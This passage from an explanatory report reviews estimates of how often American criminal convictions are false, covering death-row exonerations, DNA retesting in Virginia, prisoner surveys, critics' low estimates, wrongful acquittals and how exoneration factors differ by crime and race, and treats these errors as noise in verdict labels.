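Doubling sounds like a strong assumption, but the 2.2% is artificially low because it already treats everyone who was executed or resentenced as having no chance. Twice 2.2% is 4.4%, which is about the final estimate for the whole group. So the check requires resentenced prisoners to be about as likely to be innocent as everyone else sentenced to death, and not twice as likely. The same formula gives the following results for other assumptions:

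| Assumed chance of exoneration for resentenced prisoners, had they stayed | Estimate for all death sentences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 6.6% | 5.4% |

Someone who thinks that courts mostly resentence guilty people whose trials had legal defects could reasonably defend a figure closer to 3%. A figure much below 2% is hard to defend without disputing the exonerations themselves. In an earlier study, Gross and O'Brien counted exonerations among people sentenced to death from 1973 to 1989 and found a raw share of 2.3% by the end of 2004.

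Samuel Gross and his colleagues believe that fewer than 4.1% of executed prisoners were innocent. A rate of 4.1% would mean that more than 50 innocent people were executed in the previous 35 years, and they think the courts caught more of the errors than that. They still consider it all but certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent.

### Guilty people on the list

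Death penalty supporters object most forcefully to the list of exonerations. Dudley Sharp, in *The 4.1% "Innocent" on Death Row*, calls the Death Penalty Information Center an anti-death-penalty organization and its database misleading. Sharp campaigns for the death penalty, but the complaint has some basis. The center does not require new evidence of innocence after an acquittal or dismissal, so a guilty person can get onto its list when the prosecution's case fails.

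In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate* (2018), Paul Cassell, a law professor and the main academic critic of high estimates of the error rate, also considers the center's list too broad. He says the same of the National Registry of Exonerations, arguing that it includes anyone acquitted at a retrial, but he omits the Registry's requirement of new evidence of innocence.

Gross and colleagues accept that some exonerated people are guilty but expect this to be rare, because it is hard to persuade American officials to reopen the question of guilt. They knew of one such case, which had since been reclassified. In their simulations, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7% if a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, and to 3.3% if a fifth were. The decline is linear, so the estimate would be about 2% if half were guilty.

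The Registry's stricter definition gives a rough idea of how much the choice of list matters. Christina Swarns (2026), in *It’s Time to ‘Stop Tinkering With the Machinery of Death’*, reports that the Registry has 168 exonerations of people condemned to death since 1976. The center has 203 since 1973. Some of the 35 missing cases are probably too early for the Registry's main list. But if all 35 people were guilty, and the study's list contained the same proportion of guilty people, the estimate would be about 3.4%.

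A rate as low as Scalia's 0.027% would mean that only two of the 7,482 people were innocent. Doubts about individual names on the list can't lower the estimate that far.

The list has also had gaps. In February 2021 the Death Penalty Information Center announced that it had found 11 exonerations it had never recorded. If any of them fell within the study's period, the count of 117 was too low.

### Innocent people nobody found

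The 4.1% figure is the share of innocent people only if every innocent prisoner who stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years is exonerated by then. Gross and colleagues call this assumption conservative, and later cases show that it is false. Elwood Jones, sentenced to death in Ohio in 1996, spent 27 years on death row before a judge ordered a new trial. The prosecution had withheld thousands of pages of evidence, including information about another person's alleged confession. In December 2025 a new prosecutor dropped the charges and said she was not convinced that Jones had committed the murder. In the 2014 study, he is one of the 3,449 people still on death row.

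Late exonerations like his are not unusual. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty* reports an average wait of 13 years for all those exonerated from death row, but 38.7 years for those exonerated in 2024. Texas's highest criminal court declared Kerry Max Cook innocent that year, so he could not have been among the 117 either.

Gross and colleagues argue that undiscovered innocent prisoners probably outnumber guilty ones who were exonerated. The way the estimate is calculated supports this. The 216 people who stayed on death row longer than 21.4 years represent everyone who would still have been there if prisoners had left only by exoneration, about 96% of the original group. If one of the 216 was innocent, the estimate should rise by about 0.4 percentage points, which would offset the error if a tenth of the exonerated prisoners, about 11 people, were guilty.

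A reviewer of the paper suggested a different model, in which only some prisoners ever get a serious campaign to clear them. Gross and colleagues thought this would be a valuable test of their result but said it needed more complete data. Nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis. They did repeat the calculation with another standard estimator (Fleming-Harrington) and got almost identical results, but this check relies on the same assumption about who leaves death row.

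### How old the evidence is

The calculation also pools trials from three decades as if courts made errors at the same rate throughout, a problem Hughes pointed out when the study appeared. The problem is greatest at the end of the curve, because anyone who had been under sentence for 21.4 years by the end of 2004 was convicted by mid-1983. If capital trials have become more accurate since then, 4.1% is too high for recent ones.

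Gross and colleagues argue that DNA testing before trial, the obvious reason to expect fewer false convictions, helps mainly in rape cases, and that DNA tests after conviction accounted for only 18 of 142 death row exonerations (13%). By September 2026, the Death Penalty Information Center put the share of its exonerations with DNA evidence at about 17%. DNA testing therefore could not have prevented most of the known errors. Gross and colleagues had no specific evidence that the error rate had changed, but they noted that the number of death sentences and the places that impose them had changed a great deal.

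### An estimate from DNA alone

In *Innocents Convicted* (2007), D. Michael Risinger avoided the argument over lists by counting only people whom DNA had cleared. He looked at death sentences from 1982 to 1989 for murders that included rape, where the attacker is likely to have left biological evidence. By February 2006, DNA had cleared 11 of the people sentenced.

Risinger estimated the number of death sentences for rape-murder in those years from a sample of 406 cases. He reduced that number by a third because Innocence Project data indicated that only about two thirds of such cases would still have usable DNA. Dividing the exonerations by the number of testable cases gave 3.3%. Risinger treated this as a minimum and thought the maximum was probably around 5%.

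Even Cassell sees little doubt that these people were innocent. He objects that 11 cases are a small basis for broad conclusions, as Gross and colleagues had also noted. With 11 exonerations among somewhat more than 300 testable cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, allowing for chance alone. Cassell also questions whether trials from the 1980s represent current ones, since laboratories can now test DNA before trial. This argument is stronger against Risinger's figure than against the 4.1%, because rape-murders are the capital cases in which early DNA testing helps most.

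The similar results are some reassurance that guilty people on the center's list did not produce the 4.1% estimate. The two results are not fully independent, since both studies count people exonerated from death row and the years overlap. Risinger's method also finds only errors that DNA can reveal, so it cannot clear a man who had sex with the victim but did not kill her.

### Exonerations since the study

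The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* counted at least 203 exonerations since 1973 as of November 2026. Jones's was the only one in 2025. The total was 144 when the study appeared in April 2014. Gross calculated then that more than 200 of the nearly 8,500 people sentenced to death since 1973 were innocent and had not been exonerated, according to the Center's *The Problem of Innocence Is Worse Than Was Thought* (2014).

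The list has grown by 59 since then, including the 11 older cases that the center had missed. This growth shows that the 1.6% figure from 2004 was far from final, but it does not confirm the estimate, because more exonerations would also have followed if the true rate were 3%. The 203 exonerations now listed equal about 2.4% of the 8,500 death sentences, or slightly less if sentences imposed since are included.

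The center also publishes a ratio of one exoneration for every eight executions. The ratio is high mostly because states execute only a small fraction of the people they sentence to death, so it doesn't imply an error rate of more than 10%. The study's own data have the same ratio, with 943 executions and 117 exonerations, but the estimated error rate is 4.1%.

Future exoneration totals will be harder to interpret because people keep leaving death row in ways that end the search for evidence of innocence or leave the question of guilt unsettled. Richard Glossip spent decades under a death sentence in Oklahoma before the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his murder conviction in 2025. In November 2026 he pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact, while still maintaining his innocence, and prosecutors dropped the murder charge. Justin Wolfe, who was once on Virginia's death row, also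 took a plea deal and left prison in September 2026. A plea to a related crime normally keeps a person off the lists of exonerations, whether or not he took part in the killing.

A much larger group left death row on November 5, 2026, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commuted all 548 of the state's death sentences. *Statement From Executive Director Christina Swarns on the Commutation of Death Sentences* (Swarns, 2026) counts six exonerations since 1989 of people condemned to death in California. Because the governor spared everyone at once, doubts about guilt did not determine who left, so the commutation fits the Kaplan-Meier assumption better than individual clemency does. But if exonerations become as rare for these prisoners as they did for those who left death row before 2005, most of the innocent people among them will never be cleared, and California's raw exoneration rate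 will stay low regardless of how accurate its trials were.

### Why the figure does not carry over to other crimes

Gross and colleagues decline to extend the 4.1% estimate to convictions in general, because police, prosecutors and courts handle capital cases so differently from others. They suggest that *f* might be higher for murder than for other felonies, since the authorities are more likely to pursue a difficult case on weak evidence when someone has been killed. But they know of no data that confirm or refute this.

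Their critics agree on this point. Cassell argues that rates from capital rape-murders are almost certainly too high for violent crime in general, and quotes Risinger's own warning that different kinds of crime have different error rates. The two sides disagree about the rate for other crimes, and Cassell estimates that it is below 0.1% for violent crime.

*Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021) reviewed the published estimates and found that they either ignore guilty pleas and misdemeanors or make unsupported assumptions about them. This hardly affects an estimate for death sentences, nearly all of which follow trials, but it matters a great deal for a dataset in which almost every conviction comes from a plea.

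Even other capital murder convictions may have a different error rate from death sentences. Fewer than half of the people convicted of capital murder are sentenced to death, with shares of 49% in Missouri, 31% in New Jersey and 29% in Philadelphia in the studies that Gross and colleagues cite. In interviews with jurors, lingering doubt about guilt was the strongest available predictor of a life sentence. Gross and colleagues infer that innocent people must be more common among those sentenced to life than among those sentenced to death. This is plausible but unmeasured, and the people sentenced to life never had the scrutiny that makes an estimate possible on death row.

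If Gross and colleagues are right about jurors' doubts, the rate that the Registry extrapolates from death sentences to all murder convictions may be too low for capital murder. The death row data do not show whether the rate is higher or lower for murders in which prosecutors never sought the death penalty.

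## Estimating false convictions in ordinary cases, and wrongful acquittals

Few people re-examine a conviction when nobody faces execution, so the method that works for death row can't measure errors in ordinary cases. Researchers have instead retested old evidence from hundreds of cases at once, asked prisoners whether they committed the crime, and combined rough estimates of how often trials and guilty pleas go wrong. Their figures for *f*, the false conviction share, run from below 0.1% to above 10%, largely because the studies cover different crimes and define innocence differently.

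### Retesting stored evidence

From 1973 to 1987, Mary Jane Burton, a serologist (an analyst of blood and other body fluids) at Virginia's state crime laboratory, taped or stapled swabs and bits of stained clothing into her case files. Several younger colleagues she had trained did the same. Virginia destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from those years. After DNA tests on some of the samples cleared several prisoners, the governor ordered the laboratory in 2005 to test them all, as Samuel Gross, who led the death row study, recounts in the commentary *New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%* (2017).

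The order applied whether or not the convicted person claimed innocence, so the result depends much less on the discovery probability, *d*, than a count of exonerations does.

Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, analyzed the tests for the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington. They had 714 convictions for murder or sexual assault, but few of the murders without a sexual assault gave a useful result. Their estimate therefore covers the 430 convictions in which the crime included a sexual assault:

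| Result of the DNA test | Convictions |
|---|---|
| No conclusion possible | 199 |
| Strengthens the case against the convicted person | 186 |
| Excludes the person, but does not support a claim of wrongful conviction | 16 |
| Excludes the person and would support such a claim | 29 |

The last two rows differ in what else the researchers knew about the crime. "Would support a claim" means that someone else's DNA was on the evidence and that nothing known about the case gave a probable explanation for the exclusion that was compatible with guilt. Walsh and colleagues say that such a result may still not prove a wrongful conviction.

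The researchers looked for the original case files at 56 courthouses and moved 14 convictions from the stronger category to the weaker one, and none in the other direction. In one of the 14, a man convicted of rape had confessed to attempted rape, his codefendant had testified that both men took part, and a urologist had said that the man might have been impotent at the time, so the absence of his DNA was no longer surprising.

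Of the 231 convictions with a conclusive test, 29 (12.6%) would support a claim of wrongful conviction. To extend this to all 430, Walsh and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of case that seldom produced a conclusive result, which were older cases and those where murder was the most serious conviction. This lowered the estimate to 11.6%. The adjustment works only if the inconclusive cases resemble conclusive ones of similar age and crime type. Chance also makes the estimate imprecise, since 29 out of 231 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 17%.

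The classification is less certain than the DNA results. Where court files contained relevant information, the researchers kept 11 convictions in the stronger category and moved 14 out. For another 15, they found either no file or nothing relevant in it. If court files would have changed the same proportion of those 15, about eight more would drop out and the 12.6% would fall to about 9%.

Cassell doubts that the files were a fair sample. Police may have sent evidence to Burton mainly when the attacker's identity was in dispute, and she may have kept clippings mainly when she expected to testify. Walsh and colleagues consider the sample nearly unbiased because the laboratory assigned cases to its serologists at random. Random assignment makes Burton's cases similar to her colleagues' cases, but not to cases that never reached the laboratory. Gross also raises the possibility that the sample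 was unrepresentative and accepts that this could make the estimate too high.

Cassell also objects that the researchers added five known exonerations whose laboratory files had not been available for the original study. The researchers included them because all five would have qualified if earlier tests had not already cleared the men. Leaving them out would lower the 12.6% figure to 10.6% at most, so this objection matters less than the one about selection. Cassell asked for the names in the other cases to check them, but the researchers' data agreement did not allow them to release any.

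Walsh and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. But DNA testing can also miss innocent people, which would make the figures too low. If a woman had consensual sex with a man who was then convicted of raping her, the test would match him, and the match would count as evidence of guilt in the study. The 16 people in the weaker category may also include some who are innocent.

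The rate also applies only to the period studied, because laboratories now routinely test DNA before rape trials. Gross thinks the study supports a rate of 1% to 5% across all serious felonies. The Virginia data alone do not establish that range, since they cover only crimes involving sexual assault, and even half of 11.6% would exceed it.

### Asking prisoners

In a 2019 study, the criminologists Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway took a more direct approach. They asked nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons whether they had committed the crimes that led to their most recent conviction. The prisoners filled in the forms in groups and anonymously, because the researchers expected people to answer more honestly if they knew they couldn't be identified.

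According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, two thirds of respondents took full responsibility, another quarter took at least some, and 8% said they had no involvement. Those who thought their conviction was wrong could choose among several reasons, such as that they had done none of what the court found or that they had done it without meaning to. This let the researchers separate claims of factual innocence from complaints about intent, legal procedure or the severity of the charge.

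The group's answers agreed well with the prison's own statistics on matters that both covered, such as convictions and demographic details. No record could confirm a claim of innocence, however, so the researchers developed a statistical test to estimate how many of these claims were implausible, though it would not detect a plausible lie. They estimated that about 2% of cases involved implausible claims, which reduced the 8% figure to 6%.

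Loeffler calls 6% an upper bound because he expects inaccurate answers to inflate it. A guilty prisoner may have reasons to claim innocence, even on an anonymous form, while an innocent one has little reason to claim guilt. If half of the plausible claims were false, the true rate would be 3%. But the bound isn't strict, because some innocent prisoners may report that they are guilty. Someone who bought a harmless powder believing it was cocaine would sincerely report having possessed drugs, and an innocent person who has pleaded guilty may prefer to keep saying they did it.

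The share claiming innocence varied widely by crime. It was about 2% among people convicted of drunk driving and 40% among those convicted of rape. Zalman and Norris report that an earlier survey of 1,282 prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas in the 1970s found almost the same share for rape, 37.7%. This similarity shows that prisoners' answers are stable across times and places, but men who are ashamed of the crime could give the same answers as men who are innocent of it.

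The Pennsylvania figure for rape is compatible with the much lower one from Virginia. Many of the Pennsylvania prisoners probably knew the accuser and agreed that sex had taken place, but said that it was not a crime. If the sex was consensual, the conviction is just as false as one based on mistaken identity, but DNA testing can't reveal the error.

The survey's great advantage is that it includes people who pleaded guilty, about whom death row studies reveal almost nothing. But it leaves out everyone sentenced to probation, a fine or a short stay in a local jail.

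### Multiplying components

Cassell's estimate is about 200 times lower than the prisoner survey's. He estimates that between 0.016% and 0.062% of convictions for violent crime are false. His central figure is 0.031%, close to the 0.027% that Justice Scalia quoted. He calculated these figures from an error rate for trials, a guess at how many false convictions come from pleas, and the share of cases that go to trial.

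For trials, he starts with Risinger's maximum error rate of 5% for capital rape-murders in the 1980s. He subtracts the 3.3% that DNA testing revealed, because laboratories would now catch those errors before trial, and rounds the remaining 1.7% up to 2% to be cautious. He then divides by four, because he thinks only about a quarter of violent crimes leave real doubt about who did it. In a bar fight, for instance, everyone may agree on who threw the punches. The result is an error rate of 0.5%.

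For pleas he relies on the National Registry of Exonerations, where 17% of the exonerated people had pleaded guilty when he wrote. He raises this to 20% in case such errors are harder to discover. If a share *t* of convictions comes from trials, a share *r* of those is false, and a share *s* of all false convictions comes from pleas, his calculation amounts to

$$f = \frac{t \times r}{1 - s} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.005}{1 - 0.20} \approx 0.031\%$$

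The numerator is the number of false convictions from trials, and dividing by 0.8 adds those from pleas. Cassell set the range around the result at 50% below the central figure to 100% above it, so it is not a statistical interval.

The subtraction for DNA is hard to defend. DNA testing can prevent errors in rape-murders, but Cassell applies the reduced rate to all violent crime, most of which is assault and robbery. Police seldom solve assaults by testing DNA, so the technology can't have removed most of the errors in those cases. Without the subtraction, his method gives a trial error rate of 1.25% and an overall rate of about 0.08%.

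Dividing by four also narrows the meaning of innocence. Cassell excludes cases in which the parties dispute consent or who attacked first, because he says they raise questions of legal rather than factual innocence. But a man whose accuser invented the assault did not commit the crime, and neither did someone who acted in self-defense. Cassell also lists people caught with drugs or guns among the situations with no realistic risk of convicting the wrong person. The Chicago defendants appeared to fit that description because Sergeant Watts's officers had planted the evidence.

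The weakest component is the share of false convictions that come from pleas. It was 4.5% in a set of 200 DNA exonerations that other scholars used for the same calculation in 2008. In the Registry, it was about 15% in late 2015, 17% a year later, and 20.7% by August 2021, according to Zalman and Norris. Part of the rise came from the drug cases in Houston. The share rises whenever someone finds a new group of false pleas, so it reflects how hard people have looked, and it can't be used as the true share unless *d* is the same for pleas and trials.

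The formula shows how much depends on it. With trials at 5% of convictions, the overall rate would be:

| Error rate at trial | 20% of false convictions are pleas | 50% are pleas | 95% are pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Cassell) | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.13% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4% | 0.25% | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column gives the estimate if guilty pleas are wrong as often as trial verdicts. That estimate is 16 times the one in the first column, and exoneration data cannot show which column is closest to the truth.

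George Thomas, a law professor who shares some of Cassell's skepticism, replied with an estimate based on actual claims. In *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*, Thomas (2018) used records from a North Carolina commission that investigates innocence claims from people convicted of felonies. He estimated that between 0.125% and 0.5% of the state's felony convictions are false. According to Zalman and Norris's account of the calculation, the commission closed 1,946 claims from 2007 to 2016, of which 1,498 asserted complete innocence. Thomas assumed that a quarter of these were true, and that one innocent prisoner in ten had never applied. That makes 417 innocent people among about 160,000 who served prison sentences, or roughly 0.26%.

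Cassell responded by assuming that only a tenth of the claims were true and adding people who had not gone to prison to the denominator, which produced an estimate of 0.045% from the same records. The commission had exonerated ten people, so nearly all of the people counted as innocent in both calculations are assumed rather than known to be innocent.

The Pennsylvania survey makes Thomas's assumption that 90% of innocent prisoners apply to the commission seem especially doubtful. Fewer than 1% of North Carolina prisoners claimed complete innocence to the commission, whereas 8% of Pennsylvania prisoners claimed it on an anonymous form. The states may differ, but more likely, most people who consider themselves innocent never file a claim. If a quarter of the plausible claims in Pennsylvania were true, the false conviction rate would be 1.5%, several times Thomas's figure.

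Zalman and Norris conclude that rates below 1% are almost certainly too low and that 3% to 6% is reasonable for some kinds of felony. They are persuasive about the flaws in the low estimates, but those flaws don't show that any particular higher number is correct. Their argument for higher rates is weaker, because it relies partly on the general point that a system run by fallible people could hardly be as accurate as the low estimates imply. In 2012, Zalman himself had suggested a rate of 0.5% to 1% for all felonies.

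### The missing evidence on guilty pleas and misdemeanors

Guilty pleas produce more than 90% of American convictions, and Zalman and Norris see them as the main gap in the evidence. Pleas could be rare among exonerations because innocent people seldom plead guilty, or because hardly anyone discovers it when they do.

Few false convictions that rest on guilty pleas are likely to be discovered. Prosecutors often require defendants to give up their right to appeal as part of a plea deal. Some innocence organizations accept only prisoners with several years left to serve. A plea also leaves little to investigate, since no witness has testified and no lawyer has tested the evidence in court.

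Bargaining can also give an innocent defendant good reason to plead guilty. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of being convicted at trial and would then serve ten years. The expected sentence is five years, so an offer of four may look attractive. If weaker evidence lowers the chance of conviction to 20%, the expected sentence falls to two years, and the prosecutor has to offer less than that. The best offers may therefore go to defendants with the weakest cases against them, who are probably more likely than others to be innocent. Someone in jail awaiting trial may also be able to go home at once by pleading guilty.

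Innocent people are less likely than guilty people to plead guilty. In laboratory experiments, about 20% to 50% of innocent participants accept a deal, compared with 70% to 90% of guilty ones. Cassell thinks this "innocence effect" makes pleas more accurate than trials. But the effect can reduce false pleas without making them rare. If 5% of the defendants offered a deal were innocent, and half of them accepted along with 90% of the guilty, about 2.8% of the pleas would be false. If only a fifth of the innocent accepted, the figure would be about 1.2%. The experiments test what influences the decision, with far less at stake than in court, and nobody knows what share of defendants offered deals are innocent.

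Surveys of people who have pleaded guilty vary widely in the share who say they were innocent. Zalman and Norris cite one survey in which 19% of adults and 26% of juveniles said so, another in which 6% of juveniles did, and a third in which 27% to 41% of defendants with mental illness did. The rates differ too much between groups to average into one.

In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts a conviction while openly maintaining their innocence. By one estimate, more than 76,000 people in American prisons at any given time had entered one. Some of them are surely guilty, but a dataset that records only the outcome would give all of them the same label as people who confessed in open court.

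There is even less evidence on misdemeanors, the less serious crimes that bring millions of people into American courts each year. Almost all defendants plead guilty, many with no lawyer or an inadequate one, and a study in Florida found that the hearings lasted three minutes on average. The Virginia tests, the Pennsylvania survey, Cassell's calculation and the studies of death row all leave out misdemeanors. Someone who downloads a court's whole docket will therefore have mostly labels with no estimated error rate.

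The table below compares the main estimates. The last column shows whether each figure is likely too high or too low when used as the false conviction share for the population in the first column.

| Population | Method | Estimate of *f* | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sentenced to death, U.S., 1973–2004 | Exonerations, adjusted for time under threat of execution | 4.1% | Probably low, because some innocent people are never cleared |
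| Death sentences for rape-murder, U.S., 1982–1989 | DNA exonerations divided by testable cases | 3.3% to 5% | Low at the bottom of the range, which counts only errors already found |
| Convictions involving sexual assault, Virginia, 1973–1987 | DNA tests regardless of any claim of innocence | 11.6% | Probably high, though it misses disputes over consent |
| People entering state prison, Pennsylvania, 2015–2016 | Anonymous survey | 6% | Probably high, because some guilty people claim innocence |
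| Felons sentenced to prison, North Carolina, 2006–2016 | Innocence claims and an assumed share of true ones | 0.125% to 0.5% | Probably low, because many innocent people never apply |
| Violent crime convictions, U.S. | Multiplied components | 0.016% to 0.062% | Low, because of the DNA subtraction and the plea share |
| Misdemeanor convictions, U.S. | None | None | Unknown |

### Guilty people who are acquitted

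None of these figures measures wrongful acquittals, because exonerations, the Virginia tests and the prisoner survey all start with convictions. To estimate both kinds of error, a researcher needs a second opinion on each case, including those that end in acquittal.

In a 2007 study that Zalman and Norris describe, Bruce Spencer compared the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given in 290 jury trials from four American jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001. If a judge and jury disagree about whether the defendant is guilty, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 20 of 100 trials, judges and juries must have given at least 20 wrong answers between them, even though nobody knows which ones are wrong.

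Agreement is harder to interpret because the judge and the jury may both be wrong. They hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead both. Spencer therefore used a statistical model to estimate the correct outcomes. By its estimates, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who should have been acquitted and acquitted 14% of those who should have been convicted. The 25% figure is the only estimate of *a*, the innocent conviction rate, from any of these studies.

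About 28% of the defendants in the model were not guilty. Out of 100 defendants, that gives approximately:

| Implied by Spencer's estimates | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| Not guilty | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

So about 10% of the convicted would be innocent and about a third of the acquitted would be guilty. These estimates are fragile because the trials were a convenience sample, and Spencer warned that the results did not generalize and should serve only as a basis for further studies. The method also can't fully separate what the defendant did from what the evidence justified. If everyone in the courtroom believes false testimony, the model can't detect that the defendant is innocent.

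Cassell argues that an acquitted defendant, if nothing else is known, is much more likely to be guilty than innocent, because a court must find probable cause before a trial and prosecutors are supposed to believe that they can prove the charge. In Spencer's results, by contrast, acquitted defendants are twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The dispute depends on *p*, the share of defendants who are innocent when the trial begins. If Spencer's two error rates are right but only 10% of defendants are innocent, about 63% of the acquitted are guilty. If 5% of defendants are innocent, that figure rises to 78%. Most of the acquitted are innocent only when *p* is above about 16%. Cassell's argument gives a reason to expect a low *p*, but screening by prosecutors also removes the easy cases, and most guilty defendants plead before trial. The defendants who go to trial could therefore include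 a much larger share of innocent people than those originally charged.

No one could settle this with a registry of wrongful acquittals built like the registries of exonerations. Convicted people usually start the process that leads to an exoneration, but a guilty person who was acquitted has good reason not to reopen the case. The U.S. Constitution's ban on double jeopardy also prevents the same government from trying the person again for the same offense, so there is normally no later verdict to record. A few people confess after an acquittal or face another court over the same events, but these cases would be an even less representative sample than exonerations are.

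Retesting stored evidence could work better, because it doesn't depend on anyone asking for a review. In Virginia, Walsh and colleagues removed five cases from their data after finding that those cases had ended in acquittal or dismissal. A study that kept such cases could measure how often the DNA matched the person who went free. It couldn't resolve disputes over consent, though, and most crimes have no DNA to test.

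Wrongful acquittals add few wrong labels to a dataset in which acquittals are rare. Federal juries and judges acquitted 192 defendants in the year to September 2025. Even if all of them were guilty, there would be just as many false convictions if only 0.25% of that year's federal convictions were false. Wrongful acquittals could add a larger share of wrong labels to a dataset of only jury trials, where acquittals are much more common, or to one that labels dismissed cases "not guilty". None of the studies estimates how many defendants whose cases are dismissed had committed the crime.

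## Where the errors cluster and how the written record hides them

An estimated rate of false convictions, such as 4% for death sentences, is an average. False convictions are concentrated in some kinds of case, so the chance that a verdict label is wrong can depend on the crime, the defendant or the evidence. This case-dependent noise can do more damage than random noise because a model can learn it as a pattern.

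Most evidence about where wrongful convictions cluster comes from exonerations, so the patterns reflect which errors people discover as well as which ones courts make.

### The six factors

The National Registry of Exonerations codes six factors that contributed to the convictions on its list. Berube, Wilford and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Patterns Across the Six Canonical Factors Underlying Wrongful Convictions*, reproduce its definitions, which come to this:

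- Mistaken witness identification: at least one witness wrongly identified the person as someone they saw commit the crime.
- Perjury or false accusation: someone else incriminated the person with a false statement that was perjury, or would have been if made under oath.
- False confession: the person made a statement to law enforcement that officers treated as an admission of taking part in the crime or being present at it.
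- False or misleading forensic evidence: faulty or misleading expert evidence may have led to a wrong conclusion about the facts.
- Official misconduct: police, prosecutors or other officials significantly abused their authority in a way that contributed to the conviction.
- Inadequate legal defense: the trial lawyer's work was obviously and grossly inadequate.

The mix of factors varies with the crime. The first five columns below use 2023 data from the National Registry of Exonerations, as reported by Sloan and Cebak (2024) in *Criminal Exonerations*. The last column covers the 147 exonerations that the Registry first counted for 2024. The columns add up to more than 100% because most cases have several factors.

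| Factor | All crimes | Murder | Sexual assault | Child sex abuse | Drug possession | Exonerated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 64% | 73% | 45% | 85% | 65% | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 60% | 74% | 42% | 44% | 64% | 71% |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | 30% | 66% | 13% | 2% | 26% |
| Inadequate defense | 27% | 35% | 20% | 30% | 4% | 33% |
| Misleading forensic evidence | 24% | 28% | 34% | 26% | 23% | 29% |
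| False confession | 12% | 23% | 9% | 7% | 2% | 15% |

The causes of false convictions vary by crime, largely because prosecutors prove each crime differently. A woman raped by a stranger may have to pick him out of a lineup, and she may choose the wrong man. A child who accuses a relative already knows who he is, so a false conviction in such a case is more likely to rest on a false accusation than on a mistaken identification.

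The Registry found official misconduct in 70 of the 97 exonerations for 2025 (72%), according to an extract in *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026). An extract in *April 14* (The Charles Smith Blog, 2026) reports misleading forensic evidence in 39 of the 97 (40%), up from 28% of the 158 exonerations now known for 2024. With so few cases, part of that rise may be chance.

The figures for drug exonerations reflect a few scandals more than they reflect drug cases in general. Gross, Possley and colleagues (2022) counted 554 drug exonerations in *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022*. Police had framed the defendants in 259 of them, mostly in three groups of cases. Another 157 came from Houston, where a laboratory tested the drugs after people had pleaded guilty. Together these make up three quarters of the total.

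The figures for misconduct depend on how thoroughly someone has re-examined the case. Misconduct appears in 78% of death penalty exonerations but only 41% of sexual assault exonerations. Gross and colleagues warn that part of this gap may not be real, because death penalty cases get much closer scrutiny, while a DNA test can clear a man of rape without revealing how the police built the case against him.

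The six factors explain known errors after the fact, which limits their use as warning signs. Nobody can code an identification as mistaken until they believe the defendant is innocent. At the time of the verdict it is just an identification, and most identifications that lead to convictions may be correct. A dataset of ordinary convictions has no columns for these factors.

### Race

Black people are 13.6% of the American population but 53% of the first 3,200 exonerees in the Registry. Their share is 69% for drug crimes, 64% for robbery, 59% for sexual assault and 55% for murder. It is much lower for child sex abuse (28%) and white-collar crime (10%).

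Comparing exonerated people with the whole population mixes two things, the chance of facing prosecution and the chance that a conviction is false. For labels, only the second matters. Black people are 40% of prisoners serving time for murder, against 55% of those exonerated of it. Dividing each group's share of exonerations by its share of prisoners gives the relative rate:

$$\frac{0.55/0.40}{0.45/0.60} \approx 1.8$$

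Gross and colleagues conclude that a Black person convicted of murder is about 80% more likely to be innocent than other people convicted of murder. By the same method, a Black prisoner serving time for sexual assault is more than three times as likely to be innocent as a white one.

Both results assume that the discovery probability, *d*, is the same for each group. Gross and colleagues think it improbable that innocent Black prisoners have a big advantage in getting exonerated, and the delays before exoneration support this view: Black people exonerated of murder waited about 16 years on average, and white people about 13. But according to the race report, most of the recent exonerations of long-serving Black prisoners were due to conviction integrity units in a handful of big cities. If more Black prisoners than white ones come from places with such a unit, *d* is higher for them. In rape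 cases, DNA testing can correct a mistaken identification but not a lie about consent, so *d* is higher for convictions that depend on identification, and those more often involve Black defendants. The true differences could therefore be smaller than 1.8 and 3, although it would take a large gap in *d* to eliminate them.

The factors also differ by race within the same crime:

| Share of exonerations with | Black defendants | White defendants |
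|---|---|---|
| Murder: any official misconduct | 78% | 64% |
| Murder: misconduct by police | 58% | 38% |
| Murder: misconduct by prosecutors | 48% | 45% |
| Murder: witness tampering | 42% | 25% |
| Sexual assault: mistaken identification | 74% | 53% |

The last row has a well-studied cause. White Americans are much more likely to mistake one Black stranger for another than one white stranger for another. Black men convicted of raping white women account for 44% of the sexual assault exonerations with a mistaken identification, but fewer than 11% of sexual assaults in the United States are committed by Black men against white women.

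Most of the errors in this cluster are in older convictions. As of 2022 the Registry had no DNA exoneration from a rape conviction later than 2007, which Gross and colleagues attribute to routine DNA testing before trial. A few may still come, since exonerations usually take years, but a rape conviction from 2020 is a more reliable label than one from 1985. A dataset that pools them without dates hides this difference.

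### How the factors combine

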